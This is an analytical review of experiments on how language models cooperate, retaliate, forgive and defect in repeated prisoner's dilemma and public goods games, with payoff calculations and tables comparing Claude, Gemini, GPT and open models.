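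Similarity can support cooperation in one round for a player who reasons as follows. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and X is the chance that the other player will switch to defection if I do. By defecting I get P with probability X, and T otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ X × P + (1 − X) × T, which rearranges to

X ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the formula for the patience threshold, with similarity in place of the chance of another round. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because my choice doesn't cause the other player's. But it gives a prediction for each set of payoffs:

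| Version | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| All payoffs times ten | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 extra points if the other cooperates | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 8 extra points if the other cooperates | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

(For the last version, the caption in the paper gives 7 extra points, but the predicted threshold in the text implies 8.)

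Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B behaved much as the formula predicts. They reached full cooperation at 60 to 80 per cent similarity with the standard payoffs, and were already close to it at 10 to 30 per cent with the extra points. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten made no qualitative difference.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more, and at lower similarity, when the extra points were available. But its cooperation still fell when similarity was very high, which the formula can't explain. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the payoffs or the similarity. Kundu and colleagues asked for only ten answers per setting, but the shift in the first three models is too large for the small sample to matter much.

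These models therefore cooperated more as T rose from 3 to 6 and then to about 11. Greed stayed at 1 point throughout while the value of mutual cooperation rose, and the models responded to the changing balance between the two, not simply to the largest number in the table. Their written reasoning supports this, since it mostly cited the model's own payoff and seldom the total for both players.

The lack of a scaling effect is compatible with the results for Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano. The biggest changes in *More at Stake* came with fractions, whereas Kundu and colleagues tried only larger whole numbers and had the models reason step by step before answering. In another variant, Kundu and colleagues removed the numbers and only ranked the outcomes from best to worst. The models then made up payoffs, usually the standard ones or a multiple of them, and cooperated less at the similarity levels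 where they had previously switched between defecting and cooperating.

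## Do models defect when they know the last round?

Some models cooperate for nine rounds of a ten-round game and then defect in the tenth, whoever they are playing. Others cooperate to the end with partners who cooperate, and a few defect from the start. There is little evidence that any model reasons backward from the last round to the first. Several respond more to how the prompt describes the ending than to the number of rounds left.

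### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly three times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 3 neither has a future to lose, so both earn more by defecting whatever the other does. Backward induction then moves to round 2. Both players can predict that they will get 1 point each in round 3 regardless of what happens before it. Cooperating in round 2 therefore can't buy any later cooperation, and defecting earns more there too. The same reasoning applies to round 1, with 2 points still to come:

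| Round | Points still to come | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 or 0 | 5 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 or 1 | 6 or 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 or 2 | 7 or 3 |

(In each pair, the first number applies if the other player cooperates in that round, and the second if they defect.)

Each player ends with 3 points instead of the 9 they would have earned through steady cooperation. The same argument applies to ten rounds or a thousand, as long as both players know the number.

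Defecting in earlier rounds takes more reasoning about the other player, though. To defect in round 3, a player only has to understand the payoffs. To defect in round 2, they must also expect the other player to defect in round 3 whatever happens. To defect in round 1, they must expect the other player to have reasoned the same way about them. If a player doubts any of these steps, the case for defecting earlier can fail.

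### Why a selfish player might cooperate until near the end

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) models players who can't be sure whether their opponent cares only about points or plays tit-for-tat.

A small example shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that the other player uses tit-for-tat, and suppose that otherwise they always defect. Over three rounds, a player who defects throughout earns 7 points against tit-for-tat (5, 1 and 1) and 3 against the defector. Another plan is to cooperate first, copy the other player's move in round 2 and defect in round 3. That earns 11 points against tit-for-tat (3, 3 and 5) and 2 against the defector (0, 1 and 1). The second plan earns more on average if

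2 + 9q > 3 + 4q,

which means that q must be above one fifth. Over ten rounds the same comparison becomes 9 + 23q > 10 + 4q, and any chance above one in nineteen is enough. The longer the game, the less confidence a player needs in the other's good behaviour before early cooperation pays.

A selfish player can benefit from being mistaken for a tit-for-tat player. If they cooperate early, the other player keeps cooperating, whereas an early defection would reveal their selfishness and end that cooperation for the rest of the game. Two selfish players may therefore cooperate for most of the game to protect their reputations. Near the end, too few rounds remain for a reputation to be worth protecting, so the same self-interest leads one of them to betray the other.

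People tend to cooperate at first and defect towards the end, rather than defecting from the first round as strict backward induction predicts. In human studies cited in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), people started defecting earlier in each game as they played more of these games, as if they were learning to reason back one round at a time. Some people keep cooperating anyway, and having a few of them in a group can slow the decline in cooperation.

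### Three endings in one experiment

Affonso's study of April 2026 provides the most detailed record of how models behave when they know which round is last. Ten of its 38 games test cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round.

The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in a given round, for the nine models whose results Affonso lists by round. Two of the models in the table, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also played against other models.

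| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
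| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso identifies three patterns in how models end a 10-round game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of its games in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54 per cent of its games in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in all 61 games in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

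Several models don't fit neatly into a group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation roughly halved in the last round. Cooperation by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to almost nothing, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, but they miss Affonso's cut-off for that group because they had cooperated in fewer than half of their games in round 9. GPT-4o mini's cooperation fell gradually over the ten rounds, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed level.

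Gemini 3 Pro's defection at the end is the clearest sign that a model can act on knowing that no round will follow. Affonso compares this behavior to the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning fits the comparison, because they often mention trust and reputation until round 9, then write about strategy and defection instead. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is also the most profitable plan against tit-for-tat.

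But Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step of backward induction. It cooperated exactly as often in round 9 as in round 8, although a player who expects the other to defect in round 10 has a reason to defect in round 9. A model that had learned the rule "defect in the last round" from its training text would produce the same figures. Games of three, seven and twenty rounds, some with no round counter, would help to show whether the model follows a fixed rule or works out what it would lose in later rounds by defecting.

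GPT-5 Nano's play matches backward induction, but a player who considered one round at a time and noticed that defection always earns more would play the same way. Games with no known last round could distinguish the two explanations, because backward induction needs a last round to start from, while a player who considered each round alone would still defect. Every game in this study had an announced end, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

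The study's totals don't all agree. The two parts of the design come to about 57,900 games, but the reported total is 51,906. A note on the endgame analysis lists between 7 and 20 games per model, too few to add up to the 7,668 games the analysis reportedly covers. The larger counts in the table add up to 7,668 across all 25 models, and they match the percentages, since 56.9 per cent is 41 of Opus 4.6's 72 games. If those counts are right, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 11 points either way, far too small to explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

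With only one game per pairing, the results don't show how consistently an advanced model ends its games against the same opponent. The pooled figures also include at least one game in which players lose everything if they collectively take too much from a shared resource. In such a game, holding back can be the most profitable last move, so backward induction doesn't predict zero cooperation.

### Does Claude value cooperation for itself?

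Affonso suggests that for models such as Opus 4.6, cooperation is a "terminal value", something the model pursues even when it brings no later benefit. Fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning up to the last round. Affonso concedes, however, that these models may not apply backward induction to cooperation.

The 57 per cent has a plainer explanation. Some of the programs defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of defections, compared with 92.8 per cent of cooperative moves. If a share x of its opponents cooperated in round 9, and it answered them in round 10 as it did in every other round, its cooperation rate in round 10 would be

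0.928x + 0.045(1 − x).

With x at 60 per cent, this gives 57.5 per cent, almost exactly the observed figure. The 60 per cent is an assumption, because Affonso does not report how the opponents played in round 9, but it is plausible. The share was 72 per cent over all rounds, and it should fall as a game goes on, because programs such as grim trigger stop cooperating for good once Opus 4.6 defects on them. Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 72 per cent in round 7 to 56 per cent in round 9 and then stayed level. The formula matches its cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 if 58 per cent of opponents cooperated in round 8 and 59 per cent in round 9. These shares are nearly equal, so nothing suggests that its behaviour changed in the last round.

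The same calculation gives a different answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did respond to the end of the game, though less completely than Gemini 3 Pro. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated after 88.7 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and 8.8 per cent of their defections. Reciprocity alone would explain its behaviour in the last two rounds only if the share of cooperating opponents had fallen from 65 per cent to 29 per cent in a single round. Such a sudden drop is very unlikely because most of the programs don't know which round it is.

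Opus 4.6 probably cooperated in the last round with nearly everyone who had just cooperated and with almost nobody else. That rules out the possibility that it values cooperation unconditionally. It leaves open whether Opus 4.6 prefers not to betray a cooperative partner or just keeps reciprocating without considering that the game is about to end. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the advanced Claude models cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds with the program that always cooperates. They passed up 2 extra points in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, but both explanations predict that.

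A simple test would be to ask the model, before its last move, how many rounds remain and which option would earn it more. If it answers both questions correctly and still cooperates, it hasn't overlooked the end.

### Does betrayal come earlier with experience?

Jung and colleagues tested whether five small open models betray earlier and earlier, as people do. Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B follow instructions without built-in reasoning.

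Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a group, and in each episode every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Players didn't know whom they were facing, but they saw the moves so far in the current match and the total number of cooperative and defecting moves in earlier episodes. The researchers recorded the round in which each player first defected. If models learn as people do, that round should come earlier from one episode to the next.

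The models showed no clear human-like pattern. People typically cooperate for a while and then switch to defection, so their first defection marks the end of cooperation. The models often defected early for no apparent reason or switched back and forth, so their first defection may not mark that point. For example, a model might defect once in round 2 and then cooperate until the end. The round of first defection also can't reveal an endgame effect unless the players know that a match lasts ten rounds.

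In some groups, two of the five copies had instructions to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. This made the other three copies cooperate more in groups of reasoning models and less in groups of the other two models.

Qwen3 8B's written reasoning shows one way cooperation can fail long before a game ends. In round 3 of a 30-round game, the model used p for the probability that the other player would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, and it defected because the second is always larger. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the other player will respond over the remaining 27 rounds.

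Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, without changing the payoffs or rules, to remind the models that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. In the groups, the reasoning model cooperated more and defected later with the reminder, while the model without built-in reasoning changed little.

The reminder also worked in the 30-round games, where the models played against generous programs, which help sustain mutual cooperation, and extortionate ones, which take more than their share. Before the reminder, Qwen3 8B's cooperation rate was 53 points higher with generous programs than with extortionate ones. After it, the gap was 80 points. Jung and colleagues compare the 80 with an average of 29 for all three reasoning models, which makes the gain look like 51 points instead of 27.

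The reminder would not change the choice of a player who had reasoned back from the last round, because it gives no new information about the game. Qwen3 8B therefore seems to have defected because it did not consider later rounds at all. The reminder may also have worked as a hint about which answer the experimenters wanted.

### Do models count the rounds or recognise the kind of game?

A model may behave differently when told which round is last because it reasons through what a known or open ending implies, or because it recognises a familiar type of game and gives the usual answer. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by changing how they describe the ending without changing the incentives.

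Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did this when they repeated a human experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005) with six models. These were GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some prompts announced one, two or four rounds. Others gave a chance of 0, 50 or 75 per cent that the game would continue after each round, which produces the same lengths on average. The table shows how often players cooperated:

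| Average length | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 rounds | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The first row is the most informative because its two descriptions mean the same thing, since a game with no chance of another round has only one round. People treated the descriptions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described the game as having a zero chance of continuing.

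The models' average cooperation also barely changed when the chance of another round rose from 50 to 75 per cent, while people's rose by 10 percentage points. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, which puts the patience threshold at 35/65, or about 54 per cent. A player who cares only about points should therefore cooperate with a grim-trigger player at 75 per cent but not at 50.

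The two Claude models accounted for nearly all of the response to random endings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5 per cent of its decisions when the prompt announced one round, and in all of them when the prompt gave a zero chance of another round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 25 per cent under the first description and 62.5 per cent under the second. The other four models averaged about 9 per cent under both. In the games with an average of four rounds, these four cooperated slightly less with a random ending (14 per cent) than with a known one (18 per cent). Each model made only about 32 decisions in each one-round condition, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase from 12 cooperative choices to 32 is too large to be due to chance.

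Zheng and colleagues conclude that wording about the future can prompt models to cooperate more than the incentives justify. The results for the two Claude models fit that conclusion, but those for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 don't, because both almost always defected under either description. These averages pool all the rounds of a game, so they don't show whether any model waited until the last round to defect.

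Teo reaches a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 in the public goods game. In one prompt, Teo told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and in another, that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 32B model with instruction training contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more of its 20 tokens when it didn't know which round would be the last, depending on the sampling temperature. Smaller models, and versions without instruction training, contributed about the same in both cases.

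Theory predicts the direction of the 32B model's response, because the stated 80 per cent chance of continuing is well above this game's patience threshold of 12/24, or 50 per cent. That chance gives only five rounds on average, half the announced ten, so a model that simply cooperated more when it expected more rounds would have contributed less under the indefinite horizon.

To test the effect of a known last round, Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt. The 32B model kept up its contributions at every temperature but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. But when the prompt stated what the other players would give, the model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, much like people who cooperate conditionally. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and doesn't work out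 what the current round requires.

The last-round test is less convincing than the comparison of horizons. The final-round prompt that Teo prints gives the game's length as ten rounds, lists the results of only two, and then labels the next round final. If the experiment used prompts like this, the model had contradictory information and could reasonably have ignored the statement that the round was final. In the ordinary games, the model had to count the past rounds, whereas Affonso's prompt gave the round number. That difference may explain part of the contrast with Gemini 3 Pro. Teo attributes the contrast to the larger size of the models that defect at the end. Adding a round counter to the Qwen prompts would show how much of the contrast comes from the prompt.

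### Lessons from shorter games

A strategy that suits one game can also carry over into another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups first played three-round games, where the end is always near. After each of these games, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which appeared in the players' later prompts.

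| Preparation | Average earnings in the ten-round game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One three-round public goods game | 199.0 |
| All the practice games, in random order | 182.0 |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas, then the public goods game | 153.6 |
| The same sequence with generic lessons | 251.1 |

Contributions also collapsed sooner in the groups with strategic lessons. The last row shows that the practice games alone did not reduce earnings. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the strategic lessons with general advice, such as considering the options carefully, players earned more than those with no preparation.

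The lessons summarised short games in which players mostly defected. One DeepSeek-V3 player cited the earlier prisoner's dilemma to argue for defecting from round 1 of the new game, although the new game had ten rounds and a punishment option. Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of pessimism in 62 per cent of the reasoning they coded from groups given the full set of strategic lessons, and in less than 5 per cent from groups given generic lessons.

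The players seem to have recognized the situation without calculating, but they were also following advice. A person whose coach says that the others will defect might defect too, even after counting the rounds correctly. The size of the loss is also uncertain. In another part of the study, players earned 184.4 tokens in what appears to be the same game without preparation. The 27-token difference between the two results is nearly half of the 58 tokens that players seem to have lost because of the full set of lessons.

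The other part tested whether talking helps. In a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by cheating if all the others cooperate, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In the public goods game, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Messages brought full contributions and higher earnings only when the pot's multiplier was 4. With four players, each contributed token then returns exactly one token to its owner, so a player gains nothing by free-riding.

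Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, also let models exchange messages in games that the players knew would last ten rounds. They tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in four games. Messages changed the payoffs that most models earned in most games, but in no predictable direction. They tended to lower cooperation when the prompt had told the players to be selfish.

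## What do models fall back on when cooperation breaks?

Most models answer a defection with a defection, but they differ in what they do next. Some return to cooperating once the other player does, and some offer to cooperate before then. In one study, three models never returned to cooperating under some conditions. A few models hardly cooperate in the first place. Retaliation is the only fallback that several independent teams have found in many models, and the same model can have different fallbacks in different tests.

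Two studies from 2026 directly examine what models do after a betrayal. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked models what they would do after every possible outcome of a round. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, deliberately broke cooperation and then had the betrayer make amends. The table lists their results alongside those of earlier experiments and defines each fallback in terms that an observer can check against the record of play.

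| Fallback | Observable test | Models and studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Cooperates after cooperation, defects after a defection | Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, Gemini 3 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 (Affonso); Gemini Pro (Yao and colleagues) |
| Permanent retaliation | Still defects after the other player returns to cooperation, and after both defect | GPT-4o, and under some conditions Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Pal and colleagues); possibly GPT-4 (Akata and colleagues) |
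| Forgiveness | Cooperates again after retaliating, once the other player does or sooner | Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B (Pal and colleagues); Gemini Pro (Yao and colleagues) |
| Norm enforcement | Pays to punish a player who wronged somebody else | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (Li and Shirado); o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Steady defection | Defects in nearly every round, even after cooperation | GPT-5 Nano (Affonso); o1-mini in most rounds (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) |
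| Fixed play | Keeps to one level of cooperation whatever the others do | Possibly o3-mini at low and medium effort (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) |
| Instability | Switches back and forth when the others' play gives no reason to | Possibly o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues); small open models (Jung and colleagues) |

These tests can distinguish a model that would retaliate forever from one that would forgive anything only if the opponent defects at some point. Defecting in response is weak evidence that a model is trying to punish, because defection earns more in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma anyway. In Pal's test, GPT-4o always defected after the other player had exploited it, but when GPT-4o was the victim in Li and Shirado's experiment, the model rarely paid to punish.

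### Responses to the last move

How often a model cooperates after an opponent's cooperation, and how often after a defection, varies widely among the 25 models that Affonso tested. Four of them show the range:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% of 469 rounds | 4.5% of 179 rounds | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% of 3,066 | 0.3% of 1,875 | Grudge-holder |
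| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% of 1,043 | 1.0% of 2,359 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% of 1,157 | 22.2% of 1,957 | Anti-reciprocator |

Thirteen of the 25 models clearly retaliated, cooperating after more than 60 per cent of cooperative moves and fewer than 10 per cent of defections. They were all six Claude models, the three Gemini 3 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Eight more showed the same pattern less strongly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, cooperated after 51 per cent of cooperative moves and 23 per cent of defections.

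Affonso calls three models unconditional defectors and says they play the same way whatever the opponent does. This description fits GPT-5 Nano well. It fits GPT-5 Mini less well, because that model rarely cooperated but did so more often after its opponent cooperated (10.5 per cent of the time) than after its opponent defected (2.8 per cent).

Llama 3.3 70B is the odd one out, because it cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso concludes that an opponent could exploit it by defecting. The gap of 8 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it may come from pooling ten different games. Take an invented player who ignores its opponents and simply cooperates more in one game than in another:

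| | Cooperates | Rounds after cooperation | Rounds after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 10% of the time | 80 | 20 |
| Game 2 | 30% of the time | 20 | 80 |

This player cooperates in 14 of the 100 rounds that follow cooperation (8 + 6) and 26 of the 100 that follow a defection (2 + 24). It seems to respond to defection by cooperating more, although it never reacts to anyone. One of Affonso's ten games also rewards doing the opposite of the crowd, because players choose whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them turn up. Separate rates for the prisoner's dilemma would show whether Llama actually cooperates more after a defection in that game.

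### Does Gemini hold a grudge?

Affonso calls Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro grudge-holders and compares their play to grim trigger. The label applies to models that cooperate after more than 60 per cent of cooperative moves and after fewer than 3 per cent of defections.

But neither grim trigger nor tit-for-tat ever cooperates right after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.3 per cent, is in this respect closer to plain tit-for-tat than Opus 4.6 is. The two strategies come apart only when the opponent returns to cooperation. One of the programs in Affonso's experiment is well suited to showing this. It defects in round 1 and from then on does the opposite of the other player's last move:

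| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | D |
| The program against it | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| The program against it | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect after each of the program's defections, so both would score zero on the measure that defines a grudge-holder. But tit-for-tat cooperates after all four of the program's cooperative moves, while grim trigger keeps defecting after seven in a row. Affonso has published the choices from every round, so researchers could check the Gemini models' play against this program without running new games.

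Even the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain, because it amounts to about three rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. GPT-4.1 cooperated after about 3 of 195, which is low enough to meet the cut-off for grudge-holders, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence for Gemini 3 Flash's low rate is much stronger, since it cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections, compared with about 121 of 2,370 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

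Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated. This looks well below the rate for Opus 4.6, but it includes the last round, in which Gemini 3 Pro always defected. Its opponents had cooperated before 368 of the 549 rounds that followed a first round, an average of about 41 in each of rounds 2 to 10. Leaving out 41 last-round defections raises the rate to about 87 per cent, which means that Gemini 3 Pro defected after roughly one in eight cooperative moves before the last round. A player using grim trigger would defect after a cooperative move only if that opponent had defected earlier, and would then do so every time. The pooled figures don't show which opponents Gemini 3 Pro defected against.

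### Asking a model for its whole strategy

Watching models play doesn't always reveal how their strategies differ, as one test by Pal and colleagues shows. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B played the prisoner's dilemma in all 15 pairings, including each model against itself. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. The only change with exactly ten rounds was that GPT-5 defected in the last.

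Their main method avoids this problem. They gave each model the usual payoffs, called the options L and R, and described the previous round in one sentence, such as "you chose L, the other agent chose R". They asked for a choice 50 times for the first round and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes. The answers make up a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round.

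All five models always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but after the other outcomes they differed. The table shows what several known strategies do after each of these outcomes, and which model came closest to each strategy:

| Strategy | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | None |
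| Grim trigger | Defect | Defect | Defect | GPT-4o |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Forgiver | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Sometimes cooperate | Cooperate | Sometimes cooperate | Llama 3.3 70B |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o matched their strategies in every trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent, cooperating in 41 of 50 first rounds and 21 of 50 rounds after both players had defected. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 rounds after the other player had exploited it. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift because it cooperated in 27 of 50 rounds after it had defected on a cooperator.

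The middle column of outcomes matters most for identifying a grudge, because it includes the case where a model is still retaliating and the betrayer has just returned to cooperation. GPT-4o kept defecting in that case and also after both players had defected, so nothing the other player did could bring it back to cooperation. A model following win-stay, lose-shift would also keep defecting when the other player returned to cooperation, but it would cooperate again after both had defected. GPT-4 never returned to cooperation in the test by Akata and colleagues, but the program it faced defected only once, so GPT-4 could have been either holding a grudge or following win-stay, lose-shift.

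Affonso's two rates don't capture these distinctions. The cooperation rate after an opponent's defection combines rounds in which the opponent exploited the model with rounds in which both defected. A player using Forgiver never cooperates after being exploited and always cooperates after mutual defection, so its average depends on how often each occurs.

### What a forgiving strategy costs

A complete strategy also lets researchers work out how a model would score against opponents it has never met. If an opponent always defects against Forgiver, Forgiver cooperates in round 1, retaliates in round 2, cooperates again in round 3, and continues alternating. The defector earns 5 points, then 1, then 5, then 1, for an average of 3 points per round, the same as steady cooperation earns.

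If the game may stop after any round, the order of these payoffs matters. If δ is again the chance of another round, the defector expects 5 + δ points over each pair of rounds and a cooperator 3 + 3δ. The defector does better if

5 + δ > 3 + 3δ,

which holds for any δ below 1. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, always defecting earns 7.3 points on average and always cooperating earns 6. So Forgiver discourages defection less well as games get shorter.

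Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of stopping after each round. Claude chose Forgiver every time. Llama played generous tit-for-tat when the prompt mentioned no chance of stopping, but switched to grim trigger at all four probabilities, even 1 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the game got shorter, as theory predicts. But neither model's strategy was stable, meaning that a player facing it could earn more by playing a different strategy than by playing the same one.

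They also changed the payoffs to T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, and raised x in steps from 0 to 10. A player who always defects can exploit Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift every other round, averaging 5 + x points. When x is above 5, this beats the 10 points from mutual cooperation, so a harsher fallback makes sense. As x rose, GPT-4o and Gemini both moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger, though Gemini then also defected in the first round. GPT-5 went from Forgiver to almost always defecting, while Claude kept Forgiver up to x = 9.

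Forgiving was still a successful strategy among these five models. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments between the strategies, one for each set of conditions, and Claude won 12. The original answers suggest one reason. Gemini opened with a defection in 9 of 50 trials. GPT-4o would respond by defecting for the rest of the game, while Claude would retaliate once and offer to cooperate again in round 3. The ranking might be different with more opponents that always defect.

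The method also has a weakness, because a model that sees only one round can't tell a single defection from a long run of them. Against an opponent who always defects, Forgiver would cooperate in four of the nine rounds after the first, or 44 per cent. The Claude models in Affonso's games saw the whole history, and each cooperated after at most 9 per cent of defections. Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't among them, so the difference could be due to the model. But a model may also forgive more because it can't see its opponent's earlier defections.

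Pal and colleagues also showed the models the last two rounds, which made Claude less forgiving. If the other player had exploited it two rounds earlier, Claude defected even when both had cooperated in the last round. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama all cooperated in that case. Claude would rarely be in this position, though, because its answers when shown only one round imply that it would have defected right after being exploited.

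L always stands for cooperation in the prompt that Pal and colleagues print, so a preference for the letter L, or for the first option, could have raised cooperation somewhat. Such a preference can't explain why four of the models chose R every time the other player had exploited them.

### A staged betrayal and an apology

Yao and colleagues tested forgiveness in live play with copies of Google's Gemini Pro. Two players each choose a quantity, and every unit earns 15 minus the sum of the two quantities. If both choose 5, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing alone. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1. But a player who chooses 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1. The incentives match those of a prisoner's dilemma, except that players can cooperate or betray by degrees.

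Both copies started at 5. One lowered its quantity to 4 in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. The experimenters then took over one player's moves:

| Round | What the experimenters did | The other player's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Raised the quantity to 5.625 (betrayal) | 5 |
| 7 | Cut the quantity to 2.5 (apology) | 3.75 |

Yao and colleagues list each reply under the same round as the move that caused it. Since players choose at the same time, the replies presumably came one round later.

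The model retaliated once and then returned to its cooperative quantity of 3.75, which rules out grim trigger in this run. It also didn't take advantage of the apology. If the other player stayed at 2.5, the model would earn 39.1 by choosing 6.25 but only 32.8 by choosing 3.75.

It is less clear whether the reply of 5 was a punishment. Yao and colleagues think it was, because the most profitable answer to 5.625 is about 4.7, and a higher quantity hurts the betrayer more. But choosing 5 instead of 4.7 lowered the model's own score by only 0.1 points, and both players had started at 5. The model may just have gone back to playing for its own profit.

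To describe such changes, Yao and colleagues estimate how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff compared with its own. If nothing else influences the choice, a player who chooses x against an opponent's y gives the other's payoff a weight of

(15 − 2x − y) / y.

When both choose 3.75, the weight is 1, which means both payoffs count equally in the player's choice. When a player chooses whatever earns it the most, the weight is 0. Yao and colleagues report a weight of 1 after the apology, but this formula gives 2 for 3.75 against 2.5. Their numbers are a convenient summary of play and don't measure trust.

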